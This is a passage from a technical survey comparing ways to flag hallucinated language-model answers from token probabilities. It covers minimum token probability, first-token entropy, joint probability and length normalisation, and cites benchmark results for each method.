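The minimum token probability depends on which tokens count as part of the answer. In the Sydney sentence, "The" had a probability of 0.90. If the model could equally well have opened with "It's" or "Australia's capital", that probability might have been 0.25. "The" would then set the minimum at 0.25, and the joint probability would fall from 0.222 to 0.062, even though the model's uncertainty about the capital would be unchanged. Punctuation can cause a similar problem when ending the sentence and adding a clause are both likely.

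If one scores only "Sydney", the minimum and joint probabilities are both 0.30 and the rank is 2, no matter how the sentence begins. The other words must stay in the context from which the model computes the probability, but they are left out of the minimum, the maximum and the product. Separating the answer from the other words is easy when the prompt asks for a bare name or number, or when the wording around the answer is fixed. In free prose, someone has to decide which words state the facts, as Xiao and Wang did when they measured entropy only at words for objects and actions. The probability of the end-of-text marker measures how likely the model was to stop there, which usually has little to do with whether the text is true.

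Reasoning models add a harder choice: whether to score only the final answer or the reasoning as well. Suppose a model samples "Sydney" with a probability of 0.30 while reasoning, then copies it into the final answer with a probability of 0.99. A score for the final answer alone doesn't reflect the earlier uncertainty. Scoring the reasoning too includes the uncertain token, but also many others. OpenAI says the reasoning can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. If one token in a thousand had a probability below 0.01, a trace of 10,000 tokens would almost certainly contain at least one, so its minimum would be low whether the answer was right or wrong.

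OpenAI hides its models' reasoning tokens, and its chat interface returns log-probabilities only for the visible message, so one can score only that message. With an open-weight reasoning model, one could find where the final answer first appears in the trace and score it there, though the reasoning before that point may already have made the answer likely, whether or not it is correct.

### Confidence at the first token of the answer

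For short factual answers, a single token may be enough. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, score only the first token that carries content, after skipping spaces, punctuation and template words such as "Answer:". They take the 100 most likely tokens at that position, rescale their probabilities to sum to one, and compute the entropy H. First-token confidence is then

φ = 1 − H / log 100

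The measure is 1 if one token holds all the probability and 0 if all 100 tokens are equally likely. The idea is that the first token of a short answer often determines which person or place the model names, so uncertainty about the answer shows up in the probabilities for that token.

Gabriel and Wang tested this on 1,000 questions from each of two factual question sets, PopQA and TriviaQA. Three open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered from memory, using greedy decoding, and a larger model judged each answer against a list of accepted ones. The main competitor was a method that samples ten more answers and uses another model to group the answers by meaning. Its score is the share of samples that mean the same as the greedy answer. They also asked each model to state its confidence from 0 to 100. The AUROCs, averaged over the three models, were:

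| Score | PopQA | TriviaQA | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token confidence | 0.875 | 0.764 | 0.820 |
| Agreement in meaning among samples | 0.839 | 0.748 | 0.793 |
| Agreement in exact wording | 0.834 | 0.748 | 0.791 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.705 | 0.695 | 0.700 |

First-token confidence had a higher AUROC than agreement in meaning for every model on both question sets, but the difference was statistically significant in only three of the six comparisons. Gabriel and Wang therefore claim that it matches the sampling method while requiring about one-eleventh as much generation. The correlation between the two scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.76, and combining them raised the AUROC by only 0.021 on average.

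A score might also predict errors well just because wrong answers tend to be longer. Once Gabriel and Wang controlled for correctness, the correlation between first-token confidence and length was close to zero on PopQA (−0.02 to −0.04). On TriviaQA it stayed at about −0.18 for two of the models, so length explains only a small part of the result.

The experiment doesn't settle whether the first token is a better sign of error than the least likely one, because Gabriel and Wang did not test the minimum token probability. They did not test the joint probability either, and they list this among the study's limits. Other limits they name are the small models, the English short-answer questions and the use of a Qwen model to judge answers, some of which came from another Qwen model. They don't expect the score to catch false answers that the model finds very likely. The score also seems to depend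 on a terse style of answer. Their skipping rule, as they describe it, would stop at "The" in the Sydney sentence, where the distribution reflects the choice of an opening word. If a model gives similar probabilities to John Adams and John Tyler, the first token could be "John" either way.

The list of 100 alternatives is a practical obstacle because OpenAI's has only 20. Someone could use 20 and divide by log 20, but the values would change. For the distribution of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, first-token confidence is 0.81 with 100 tokens and 0.70 with 20. The order of answers stays the same whenever the tokens beyond the first 20 have negligible probability, so the AUROC would probably change little, but a threshold chosen with 100 tokens could not be reused with 20. Gabriel and Wang used only 100 and suggest testing other values.

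### Scoring with a different model

If the provider returns no probabilities, one can run the prompt and the finished answer through a second, open-weight model, which assigns a probability to each token of the answer without generating any text. This makes all three statistics available for any text, but they measure how improbable the text is under the second model, not how uncertain the first model was. *SelfCheckGPT* had weak results with this substitute.

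*Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Model Generation* was a more optimistic attempt from 2024. In it Ernesto Quevedo and colleagues reduced each text to four numbers:

- the minimum token probability
- the average token probability
- the largest gap, at any step, between the most likely token and the written one
- the smallest gap, at any step, between the most and the least likely token in the vocabulary

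The least likely token in a large vocabulary has a probability close to zero, so the last number nearly equals the lowest top-token probability at any step. The team trained two classifiers, a logistic regression and a small neural network, on the four numbers. They used seven different models as the evaluator, which supplies the probabilities. These ranged from GPT-2 and BART, an older model for summarising text, to Llama-2-Chat and Gemma, each with about 7 billion parameters.

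The classifiers were trained on 10% of the examples in the HaluEval benchmark, which pairs correct answers with hallucinated ones, and tested on the rest, where random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The neural network labelled 98% of summaries correctly with GPT-J as the evaluator, and 95% of answers to questions with BART. The best accuracy on dialogue was 66%.

A test without the prompt casts doubt on the excellent results for summaries and questions. Without the source document, GPT-J reached 99% on summaries, and BART rose from 77% to 99%. No one can tell whether a summary is faithful without seeing the document, so the classifiers must have been using something else. Quevedo and colleagues checked that test data had not leaked into the training set. They suspect that the way HaluEval's makers generated the examples left a pattern in the probabilities, which the classifiers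 learned. If the hallucinated summaries just differ in style from the correct ones, 98% accuracy on this benchmark is weak evidence that the classifiers can detect errors in ordinary use.

On HELM, a set of 3,582 sentences that six models wrote as continuations of Wikipedia articles, removing the prompt lowered performance, as one would expect of a real detector. The team trained the classifier on sentences from five of the models and tested it on sentences from the sixth. Their method beat an earlier classifier based on internal activations but did worse than a newer one, MIND, on five of the six models. When seven models were compared as sources of the probabilities, GPT-J was the worst for its own sentences, with an AUPRC of 0.808 against 0.855 for Llama-2-Chat, while OPT was the best for its own, at 0.864. Using probabilities from the model that wrote the text therefore had no consistent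 advantage, at least when they were fed to a trained classifier.

The method failed on the True-False dataset, which contains 6,084 short statements about cities, animals, inventions and similar topics. All seven evaluators scored below the baselines from earlier work. The statements come without a prompt or source document, so the classifier can only use how likely the words are. Quevedo and colleagues conclude that the four numbers don't carry enough information to distinguish true statements from false ones.

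A second model may also split the text into different tokens, which changes the minimum token probability. It may have a shorter context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. When a prompt and answer were too long for an evaluator, Quevedo's team shortened the prompt, so a fact could look unlikely if its support was in the part they removed.

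## Using the minimum token probability

A factual error often takes up only a word or two of an answer. In *Hallu Entity*, Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) divided 157 biographies by ChatGPT into short units, such as "American" and "December 18, 1949", and labelled each unit true or false. The units averaged 1.63 words, and 15% were false. An average biography had 120 units, about 18 of them false.

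Averaging token probabilities over a whole answer can hide a single unlikely token. Suppose a model writes 100 tokens and gives 99 of them a probability of 0.95, but gives the other, a wrong name, 0.05. Compared with an answer in which all 100 tokens have a probability of 0.95, the geometric mean falls from 0.950 to 0.922, while the minimum token probability falls from 0.95 to 0.05. In a 10-token answer, the same wrong name would lower the geometric mean to 0.708, so averaging hides a single unlikely token more in longer answers.

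### The first token of a false phrase

The minimum can help only if the model gives at least one token of a false phrase an unusually low probability. Snel and Oh (2025) found in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* that this token is usually the first. They recomputed the logits of four open-weight models for the responses in RAGTruth, a dataset in which annotators had marked unsupported spans. They then tested how well several scores separated tokens at each position in a marked span from tokens outside the marked spans.

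Entropy and perplexity gave an AUROC close to 0.8 on the first token of a span, but every score was only slightly better than guessing on later tokens. The median span had six to eight tokens, so most tokens in a typical false span look ordinary. For example, if a model wrongly gives someone's birthplace as "Pensacola, Florida", the word "Florida" looks ordinary because it is likely to follow "Pensacola".

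Summaries show the same pattern. Liu, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Correction with Backtracking Reduces Hallucination in Summarization*, used the model Flan-T5 XL to score summaries in which annotators had marked the hallucinated spans. The first token of a hallucinated span had an average probability of 0.2, compared with 0.5 to 0.6 for tokens outside the spans. The probabilities varied widely around these averages, partly because the annotations were noisy.

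Liu and colleagues used this finding to build a decoding method that in effect keeps the minimum token probability above a threshold. If no next token has a probability of at least 0.2, the system deletes the previous token and tries another. In their example, the source document is about someone who shares a home with a dog. After "I live in", the model can only name a place, and no place is likely enough, so the system deletes "in" and writes "I live with my dog". The method raised an automatic score for faithfulness from 0.765 to 0.821 on 5,000 news articles, and by about 0.03 on two other news datasets.

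Judging a whole answer by its minimum is harder than comparing two tokens, because the minimum comes from the error only if the false token is less likely than every other token in the answer. Suppose each harmless token independently has a 20% chance of being less likely than the false one. The false token then has the lowest probability 80% of the time in an answer with one harmless token, but only 1.2% of the time in an answer with 20.

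### Comparisons with the average

In 2023, *SelfCheckGPT* compared the minimum with the average log-probability on 238 passages by GPT-3, mostly biographies. Annotators judged 73% of the 1,908 sentences to be at least partly false. The minimum was better at finding these sentences (AUPRC of 0.875 against 0.832, with chance at 0.730). But the average was better at finding true sentences (0.540 against 0.505, with chance at 0.270) and seriously wrong sentences in passages that GPT-3 hadn't made up entirely (0.389 against 0.359, with chance at 0.297). This suggests that the minimum is good at picking out the sentences most likely to be false, and the average at picking out those most likely to be true.

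Varshney, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, scored only the key phrases of GPT-3.5's answers, such as names and dates. They calculated each phrase's score as the minimum, average or length-normalised product of its token probabilities, and the minimum best identified the false phrases.

Using a second model's probabilities weakens the minimum more than the average. When LLaMA-30B scored GPT-3's sentences, the AUPRC for false sentences fell from 0.875 to 0.740 with the minimum, barely above chance, and from 0.832 to 0.754 with the average. For whole passages, the minimum correlated with human judgements in the wrong direction (−0.23), so passages with more errors tended to look safer. *SelfCheckGPT* suggests that a second model can assign low probabilities even to common words when the text isn't in that model's style. One such word is enough to set the minimum,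 but it affects an average less.

In *FactSelfCheck*, Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) scored the same GPT-3 sentences with a newer substitute, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which helped only a little. The average scored slightly higher than the minimum, at 0.792 against 0.784. On a second dataset, with questions from many fields, the minimum scored higher, at 0.262 against 0.229, but neither was much use because chance was 0.217.

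Their own detector applies the idea behind the minimum to facts instead of tokens. It extracts the facts in a sentence, checks each against other sampled answers, and gives the sentence either the highest or the average risk of its facts. The highest risk worked better on both datasets. On the GPT-3 sentences, the best version of the detector scored 0.925 with the highest risk and 0.910 with the average. Judging a sentence by its worst part therefore seems sound. The weakness of the minimum token probability is that a single token's probability is a noisy sign of whether a fact is false.

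*Lowest Span Confidence* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) made a broader comparison, using four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered, with greedy decoding, 2,000 questions from each of four datasets. Natural Questions and TriviaQA test general knowledge, while SQuAD and CoQA supply a passage that contains the answer. An answer counted as right if its embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, had a similarity of at least 0.9 to a reference answer's embedding. Each cell below gives the AUROC of perplexity, then the AUROC of the minimum token probability.

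| Model | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | SQuAD | CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.736 / 0.761 | 0.825 / 0.820 | 0.388 / 0.752 | 0.323 / 0.731 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.755 / 0.797 | 0.832 / 0.836 | 0.336 / 0.545 | 0.304 / 0.570 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.556 / 0.691 | 0.799 / 0.785 | 0.627 / 0.773 | 0.581 / 0.674 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.761 / 0.871 | 0.797 / 0.888 | 0.642 / 0.753 | 0.670 / 0.780 |

The minimum token probability was better than perplexity in 14 of the 16 comparisons, with an average AUROC of 0.752 against 0.621. Much of this gap comes from SQuAD and CoQA, where perplexity was worse than guessing for Llama-2 and Qwen2.5. There, answers counted as wrong tended to have lower perplexity than those counted as right.

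Qiao and colleagues don't explain this, but their labels may be part of the reason. They tried a second labelling rule, which counted an answer as right if its F1 score for word overlap with the reference was at least 0.5. Suppose the reference is "Canberra" and the model writes "The capital of Australia is Canberra." Only one of the six words matches, so precision is 1/6 and recall is 1. That gives an F1 of 0.29, so the rule marks this correct answer as wrong.

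That answer would also have a low perplexity, 1.12 if "Canberra" has a probability of 0.60 and the other tokens have the same probabilities as in the Sydney sentence. The bare answer "Canberra", also at 0.60, has a perplexity of 1.67, and the rule marks it as right. The full sentence has a lower perplexity because its predictable words are averaged with the uncertain one. The effect should be strongest when the prompt includes a passage, since the model can copy long phrases from it with high probability. Labels based on embeddings could be biased in the same way, because a full sentence and a bare name may have quite different embeddings.

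If this explanation is right, the labels also make the minimum token probability look better at detecting errors than it is. Long answers tend to have lower minimums because they contain more tokens, so the minimum scores well under a rule that marks long answers as wrong. Some of its lead on SQuAD and CoQA may therefore come from detecting length rather than errors.

The minimum did much worse on answers labelled by people. On 899 responses from RAGTruth, its AUROC was 0.428, below chance, and perplexity's was 0.473. On 847 open-ended responses from FELM, the minimum had an AUROC of 0.490 and perplexity 0.573. Qiao and colleagues also found that in the RAGTruth responses that contained a hallucination, the lowest-probability token fell inside a span marked as hallucinated only about 1% of the time. One of the three lowest-probability tokens did so about 25% of the time.

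The minimum in these responses therefore nearly always came from a harmless token. One possible source is the first token, which Snel and Oh excluded from part of their analysis because its logits differ from those of later tokens whether or not it is part of a hallucination.

### Why true answers get flagged

A correct name can have a low probability because many names would fit. If a model is unsure which of 50 towns someone was born in, the right town may get a probability of only 0.02. Yeh and colleagues had 17 models score the ChatGPT biographies and gave each unit the average score of its tokens. They found that scores based only on individual token probabilities over-predicted hallucinations.

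Because most units are true, a method that over-predicts errors can flag more true units than false ones. A threshold that catches 70% of the false units and wrongly flags 30% of the true ones would flag about 13 false units and 31 true ones in an average biography. In biographies where fewer than 10% of the units were false, all the methods that Yeh and colleagues tested had an F1 of only about 0.2.

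Ignoring names and numbers would prevent many false alarms, but it would also miss many errors. Yeh and colleagues found that 36% of numbers and 31% of proper nouns belonged to false units, compared with 12% of prepositions.

False alarms also occur when a model could word something in several ways, such as the opening of a sentence. In one RAGTruth response, a model invented instructions for baking hard-boiled eggs, but the least likely pair of neighbouring words was "Based on", which is unrelated to those instructions.

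An odd token split can also lower the minimum without changing the text. Suppose a model gives the single token "Canberra" a probability of 0.90 and the token "Can" 0.02, and would almost certainly complete "Can" with "berra". If it samples "Can", the reader still sees "Canberra", but the minimum is 0.02 instead of 0.90.

All of these false alarms become more common as answers get longer. If a share q of harmless tokens falls below the threshold, independently of one another, the chance that an answer with n harmless tokens contains at least one of them is

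1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If 1% of harmless tokens fall below the threshold (q = 1%), the chance of a false alarm is 18% for 20 tokens and 87% for 200. Keeping it at 18% for 200 tokens would require lowering the threshold until only 0.1% of harmless tokens fell below it. The lower threshold would miss errors with moderately low probabilities. The joint probability also depends on length.

Qiao and colleagues measured how answer length affected false alarms in their question-answering data. At thresholds that caught 80% of the wrong answers, the minimum token probability flagged 40% of the correct answers in the shortest quarter and 67% in the longest. Perplexity flagged 57% and 54%, so it had many false alarms but they didn't increase with length.

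### Averaging over neighbouring words

Qiao and colleagues propose Lowest Span Confidence as a compromise between the minimum and the average. It needs only the written tokens and their probabilities:

1. Join the tokens into words, with a break only at spaces, so that a full stop belongs to the word before it.
2. Average the token probabilities within each word.
3. Average each word's value with that of the next word.
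4. Take the lowest of these pair averages. Its negative logarithm is the risk score.

In the Sydney sentence, the last word, "Sydney.", includes the full stop, so its average token probability is (0.30 + 0.92) / 2 = 0.61. Averaging this with the 0.97 for the previous word, "is", gives 0.79. This is still the lowest pair average in the sentence, but it looks much less alarming than the minimum token probability of 0.30.

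The pair average can never fall below half the probability of the more probable word, so it only becomes very low when two neighbouring words are both unlikely. A single unlikely word can't produce a very low score, whether it is an error or just an unusual choice. One response said that France "opposed Indian" involvement in the Vietnam War, when the source said that India had opposed American involvement. The average for the quoted pair was about 0.003.

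This repair raised the average AUROC across the 16 comparisons in the table from 0.752 to 0.799. The AUROC rose from 0.428 to 0.587 on RAGTruth and from 0.490 to 0.596 on FELM. Using the lowest single word instead of the lowest pair gave an AUROC of 0.807 on the question-answering data but only 0.375 on RAGTruth. Joining tokens into words therefore explains the gain on the question-answering data, and averaging over pairs explains the gain on RAGTruth.

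The best window depends on the kind of text. With windows of five words, the AUROC rose to 0.616 on RAGTruth but fell to 0.748 on the question-answering data. Taking the lowest sentence average gave 0.671 on RAGTruth but 0.596 on SQuAD, where word pairs gave 0.779. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, the original minimum did better than word pairs, with an AUROC of 0.615 against 0.518 for the one model tested.

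Word pairs don't solve the length problem. At thresholds that caught 80% of wrong answers, word pairs flagged 30% of correct answers in the shortest quarter and 71% in the longest, a steeper rise than with the minimum. Qiao and colleagues also paired hallucinated RAGTruth responses with clean ones of similar length from the same task and scoring model. The hallucinated response had the higher risk score in only 52% of these pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Much of the apparent success on RAGTruth may therefore come from differences in task, model and length.

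### Using a quantile instead of the minimum

One can also ignore a fixed share of the lowest token probabilities in an answer by using the 5% quantile instead of the minimum, which is the 0% quantile. In an answer of 200 tokens, the 5% quantile is the tenth-lowest probability.

If 1% of harmless tokens again fall below the threshold, independently of one another, the minimum would flag 87% of harmless 200-token answers. The 5% quantile would flag fewer than one in 10,000, because at least ten tokens would have to be below the threshold. In a 20-token answer, the 5% quantile is just the lowest token, so 18% of harmless answers would still be flagged. The drawback of the quantile is that a single wrong name does not affect the score of a 200-token answer unless several other tokens are also unlikely. A low quantile is therefore better at finding answers with unlikely tokens throughout than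 answers with one isolated error.

Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Cascades*, used quantiles to decide when a small model should pass a question to a larger one. The best quantile varied from task to task, so they trained another small model to make the decision from several quantiles at once. Training that model requires labelled examples, which aren't needed to use the minimum.

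### Counting alternatives with the same meaning

Word pairs and quantiles reduce the influence of unlikely tokens without asking why they were unlikely. Claim Conditioned Probability, which Fadeeva and colleagues introduced in 2024, tries to separate doubt about the facts from doubt about the wording:

1. At each token, take a short list of the most likely alternatives.
2. Put each alternative into the text in place of the written token.
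3. Use a second model to judge whether the new text has the same meaning as the original, contradicts it or does neither.
4. Add up the probabilities of the tokens that keep the meaning, including the written one. Divide by the total probability of the tokens that either keep or contradict it.

In the earlier captioning example, "sofa" and "couch" each have a probability of 0.50 and mean the same thing, so the new score is 1. For "sofa" and "bed", the score stays at 0.50. The calculation excludes alternatives that neither match nor contradict the meaning of the chosen word. Suppose the candidates after "The capital of Australia is" are "located" with a probability of 0.40, and "Sydney" and "Canberra" with 0.30 each. "Located" begins a different kind of statement, so it is excluded, and the score for "Sydney" is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.30) = 0.50.

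The original method multiplies these scores over the words of a claim, though one could take the lowest instead. Either way, it needs the list of alternatives and many calls to a second model. It also doesn't help with rare correct names, because the 49 other possible birthplaces all contradict the right one. Yeh and colleagues found that the method still over-predicted hallucinations. As the share of false units in a biography increased, its recall rose much more steeply than its precision.

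Another method in their comparison, SAR, gives more weight to tokens that matter to the meaning of the sentence. It deletes each token in turn and measures how much the meaning changes. It had the fewest false alarms for most types of word but missed the most errors. In a biography of a politician from Santa Cruz, deleting either "Santa" or "Cruz" barely changed the measured meaning, so both tokens got low weights even though the name was informative.

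A third method, Focus, adjusts each token's score using the uncertainty of the earlier tokens it depends on. This helps with errors late in a sentence, where models tend to be overconfident. Of the last six words of sentences, 36% belonged to false units, compared with 9% of the first six. But uncertainty about an early word can also spread to true statements after it. Focus and SAR did best overall in the tests by Yeh and colleagues, who still describe the results as suboptimal.

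### Lowest windows in reasoning traces

The minimum token probability of a long reasoning trace is almost always low, so *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the least confident stretch of the trace instead. Its method, DeepConf, first computes a confidence for each position by averaging −log p over the most likely tokens there. This average is high when one token dominates, because the other tokens then have very small probabilities. It is 3.08 for probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and 1.34 for 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10.

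The method then averages these values over a sliding window of, for example, 2,048 tokens and scores the trace by its lowest window average. Brief uncertainty about wording hardly affects this score, but a long passage of uncertainty does.

DeepConf uses this score to compare several traces for the same question. It can discard the least confident traces before taking a majority vote on the answer, or stop generating a trace once confidence in its current window falls below a threshold. Comparing traces for the same question avoids some of the difficulty of setting one threshold for all questions, but it requires generating many answers.

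A window this large also brings back the dilution that the minimum was meant to avoid. If 2,047 tokens have a probability of 0.95 and one wrong number has 0.05, the geometric mean of the window falls only from 0.950 to 0.949.

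## Using the joint probability of the whole sequence

The joint probability depends on every token of an answer, so it can reflect doubt spread over many words as well as doubt about one. *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter, 2024) makes the strongest theoretical case for using it. The paper's score, G-NLL, is the negative logarithm of the joint probability of a single answer generated by greedy decoding. An answer with a joint probability of 0.50 has a G-NLL of 0.69, and less probable answers have higher values. Most competing methods sample about ten answers to the same question and measure how much they vary, which takes far more computation.

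### From a scoring rule to the most likely answer

A scoring rule compares a probability distribution with the actual outcome and returns a penalty. The rule is *proper* if a forecaster can minimise the expected penalty by stating the true distribution. The logarithmic score and the zero-one score are both proper. The logarithmic score is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome. The zero-one score is 0 if the outcome was the one the forecaster considered most likely, and 1 otherwise.

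To get a measure of uncertainty from a scoring rule, one draws answers from the model and scores the model's own distribution against them. Suppose a model answers in one word, with probabilities of 0.60 for "Canberra", 0.30 for "Sydney" and 0.10 for "Melbourne". The expected logarithmic penalty is the entropy, about 0.90. The expected zero-one penalty is 0.40, because a drawn answer differs from "Canberra" 40% of the time. For any distribution over answers y to a prompt x, the expected zero-one penalty is

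1 − max p(y | x)

The expected zero-one penalty depends only on the probability of the model's most likely answer, called the maximum sequence probability. If the model's probabilities matched real frequencies, the expected penalty would equal the chance that this answer is wrong. Fadeeva and colleagues had already used maximum sequence probability as a baseline in 2023, but without a derivation.

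Aichberger and colleagues then replace 1 − max p with a logarithm, which is easier to compute and leaves the order of the answers unchanged:

M = −log max p(y | x)

In information theory this quantity is called the min-entropy. It can't exceed the ordinary entropy, and in the example the min-entropy is 0.51 and the entropy is 0.90. Unlike entropy, it doesn't depend on how the remaining probability is divided. "Canberra" at 0.60 gives the same min-entropy whether it has one alternative at 0.40 or forty alternatives at 0.01 each, while the entropy is 0.67 in the first case and 2.15 in the second.

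Nobody can compute M exactly for a real model, because the number of possible answers is too large. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10²⁵ sequences of five tokens. G-NLL therefore takes the most likely token at each step instead of searching for the most likely sequence:

G-NLL = −Σₜ log max p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The greedy answer can't be more probable than the best answer, so G-NLL is never below M. In the earlier example with tokens A and B, the greedy answer has a probability of 0.30 and the best one 0.36, so G-NLL is 1.20 and M is 1.02. A randomly sampled answer can be much further from the maximum, so the argument doesn't justify using its joint probability.

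Aichberger and colleagues checked the approximation on artificial distributions small enough to search completely, with sequences of two to four tokens and a vocabulary of 20 or 100. Greedy decoding reliably found the most likely sequence in every setting except one, which needed beam search with two beams. Real answers are usually longer, so greedy decoding has more chances to miss the most likely sequence.

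They also prove how many sampled answers would be enough to estimate M or the entropy to within ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. If one samples from the model itself, the sufficient numbers are

for M: N ≥ log(1/δ) / P_ε

for the entropy: N ≥ (b − a)² log(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here P_ε is the total probability of all answers whose log-probability is within ε of the highest, and a and b are the lowest and highest possible log-probabilities. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, ten samples are enough for M if P_ε is 0.3. The formula for the entropy requires about 2,950 if log-probabilities range over 20 units. These are worst-case guarantees, so an entropy estimated from ten samples may still be useful, but M is easier to estimate than the entropy when a few answers hold much of the probability. This advantage shrinks in long free text, where P_ε can be tiny.

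### What G-NLL leaves out

The derivation treats the model's parameters as uncertain too. Different parameter values could fit the same training data, and each would give a different distribution over answers. Aichberger and colleagues assume that some parameter values would reproduce the true distribution, and they weight each possible set of values by how plausible the training data makes it. Under the zero-one score, the total uncertainty is then one minus the average probability that the given model assigns to the favourite answers of all these possible models. It has two parts:

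- 1 − p(y*), where y* is the given model's own favourite answer
- p(y*) minus the average probability that the given model assigns to the other models' favourites

G-NLL estimates only the first part. Suppose a model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.95 and "Canberra" 0.05, but half of the equally plausible models reverse these probabilities. The average probability of "Sydney" across the models is then 0.50, so the total uncertainty is 0.50. The first part is 0.05, and the second part, which G-NLL misses, is 0.45. G-NLL would therefore assign low uncertainty to the false answer even though the training data doesn't settle the question.

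Estimating the second part requires more than one model. *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (Malinin and Gales, 2020) measures the disagreement among several versions of a model, called an ensemble, as Xiao and Wang do. Training several adapters, which are small sets of extra weights for one large model, takes less compute. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) includes a baseline with five adapters, which compares the entropy of their averaged distribution with the average of their individual entropies. Both approaches lose the main advantage of G-NLL, which needs only one model and one answer.

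### One greedy answer against ten samples

Aichberger and colleagues tested G-NLL on TriviaQA, elementary arithmetic problems (SVAMP) and questions people typed into Google (NQ-Open). They used Llama-3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Falcon Mamba with 7 billion, each with and without instruction tuning. Each model answered once in a short phrase and once in a full sentence.

The short answers were labelled in two ways. One method counted an answer as correct if its F1 score for word overlap with the reference was above 0.5. The other used Llama-3.1-70B as a judge. The same judge labelled the sentence-length answers. Six models and three combinations of answer length and label give 18 settings, with the results for each averaged over the three question sets.

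The competitors were five entropy measures, each computed from ten sampled answers at a temperature chosen on separate questions. The best of them was discrete semantic entropy, which groups the samples by meaning and computes the entropy of the group sizes. G-NLL had an average AUROC of 0.721 against 0.707 for discrete semantic entropy, and it beat all five competitors in 13 of the 18 settings. The lead was statistically significant in five. Averaged over the six models, the AUROCs were:

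| Answers and labels | G-NLL | Discrete semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Short phrases, word overlap | 0.826 | 0.807 |
| Short phrases, model as judge | 0.720 | 0.709 |
| Full sentences, model as judge | 0.617 | 0.606 |

The scores differ much less between methods than between rows. For the instruction-tuned Llama with 8 billion parameters, G-NLL's AUROC fell from 0.722 on short phrases to 0.615 on sentences, with the same judge for both. On sentences answering NQ-Open questions, it scored 0.514 for this model, barely better than guessing. No method scored above 0.589 on those sentences with any of the models.

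The first two rows use the same short answers with different labels, and changing the labels lowered G-NLL's score as much as moving from phrases to sentences did. Labelling by word overlap marks wordy answers as wrong, and wordy answers have low joint probabilities, so part of the 0.826 may come from length. The results with a model as judge are probably a better guide to how well G-NLL detects false answers.

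A system might withhold an answer when its uncertainty is high. When Aichberger and colleagues rejected the least certain fifth of the answers, 72.9% of the rest were correct with G-NLL, compared with 71.8% with discrete semantic entropy and 72.0% with the best competing method on this test. The main advantage of G-NLL is therefore reduced computation rather than improved accuracy. It requires one generation instead of eleven (the answer itself and ten samples) and needs only the log-probabilities of the generated tokens.

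If the theory is right, a better search for the most likely answer should improve the score. On TriviaQA, greedy decoding did much better than random sampling, and beam search did slightly better still. But across all three question sets, beam search with five beams lowered the average AUROC from 0.721 to 0.709. AUROC rose slightly for short phrases but fell from 0.617 to 0.572 for sentences. Beam search also changed the answers that the judge labelled, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a better search. Still, these results give no reason to spend extra computation on beam search when answers are sentences.

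### The effect of length

The joint probability falls as answers get longer. A true answer of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.92, has a joint probability of 0.189, which is lower than the 0.222 of the false seven-token Sydney sentence. A threshold between these values would flag the true answer and accept the false one. Each token at 0.92 adds 0.083 to the negative log-probability, so such an answer has a lower joint probability than the Sydney sentence once it reaches 19 tokens.

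Length normalisation divides the sum of the log-probabilities by the number of tokens, which ranks answers in the same order as perplexity. The geometric mean of the token probabilities is 0.92 for the true answer and 0.807 for the Sydney sentence, so the true answer correctly ranks higher.

Malinin and Gales argue that normalisation is necessary for comparing sequences of different lengths, because a distribution over long sequences can have a higher entropy simply because there are more steps. They tested this with ensembles for translation and speech recognition. Their measure was the prediction rejection ratio, on which a random ordering of the outputs scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100. For the negative log-probability of the system's best output, the results were:

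| Test set | Sum | Average per token |
|---|---|---|
| English–German news translation | 30.7 | 46.6 |
| Clean speech recordings | 56.3 | 68.5 |
| More difficult speech recordings | 54.4 | 76.0 |
| Recorded meetings | 26.6 | 66.8 |

Normalisation also helped to detect unfamiliar inputs, except when Malinin and Gales gave French sentences to an English–German system, which tended to copy them instead of translating. In that case, normalisation lowered the AUROC of their best measure of disagreement within the ensemble from 0.877 to 0.796. They suggest that a long copied sentence is likely to contain at least one token that the system failed to copy, on which the models disagree sharply, and that averaging over tokens hides this disagreement.

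Aichberger and colleagues object to length normalisation for the same reason: averaging dilutes the effect of the few unlikely tokens. Suppose a wrong answer has 12 tokens, with a probability of 0.20 for the name and 0.98 for each of the others. A right answer has three tokens, with 0.60 for the name and 0.98 for each of the other two. The joint probabilities are 0.160 and 0.576, so the wrong answer correctly looks riskier. The length-normalised probabilities (geometric means) are 0.858 and 0.832, so the right answer looks riskier after normalisation.

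In their experiment, normalisation lowered the AUROC of G-NLL in all 18 settings. The drop was small for short phrases (0.826 to 0.815 with word overlap, and 0.720 to 0.713 with the model as judge) but larger for sentences (0.617 to 0.547). Sentences contain more predictable words, so a larger drop would be expected if dilution were the cause.

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because the tasks are graded differently. Speech recognition is usually graded by the share of words that are wrong, so an average uncertainty per token suits it. A factual answer is usually graded as right or wrong as a whole, so one wrong name is enough to make it wrong, however many other words are correct. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) explain in *Semantic Uncertainty* that normalising by length assumes an answer's expected uncertainty doesn't depend on its length. They consider this roughly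 true for some tasks but not for questions such as TriviaQA's, where the reference is short and a longer answer may well indicate greater model uncertainty.

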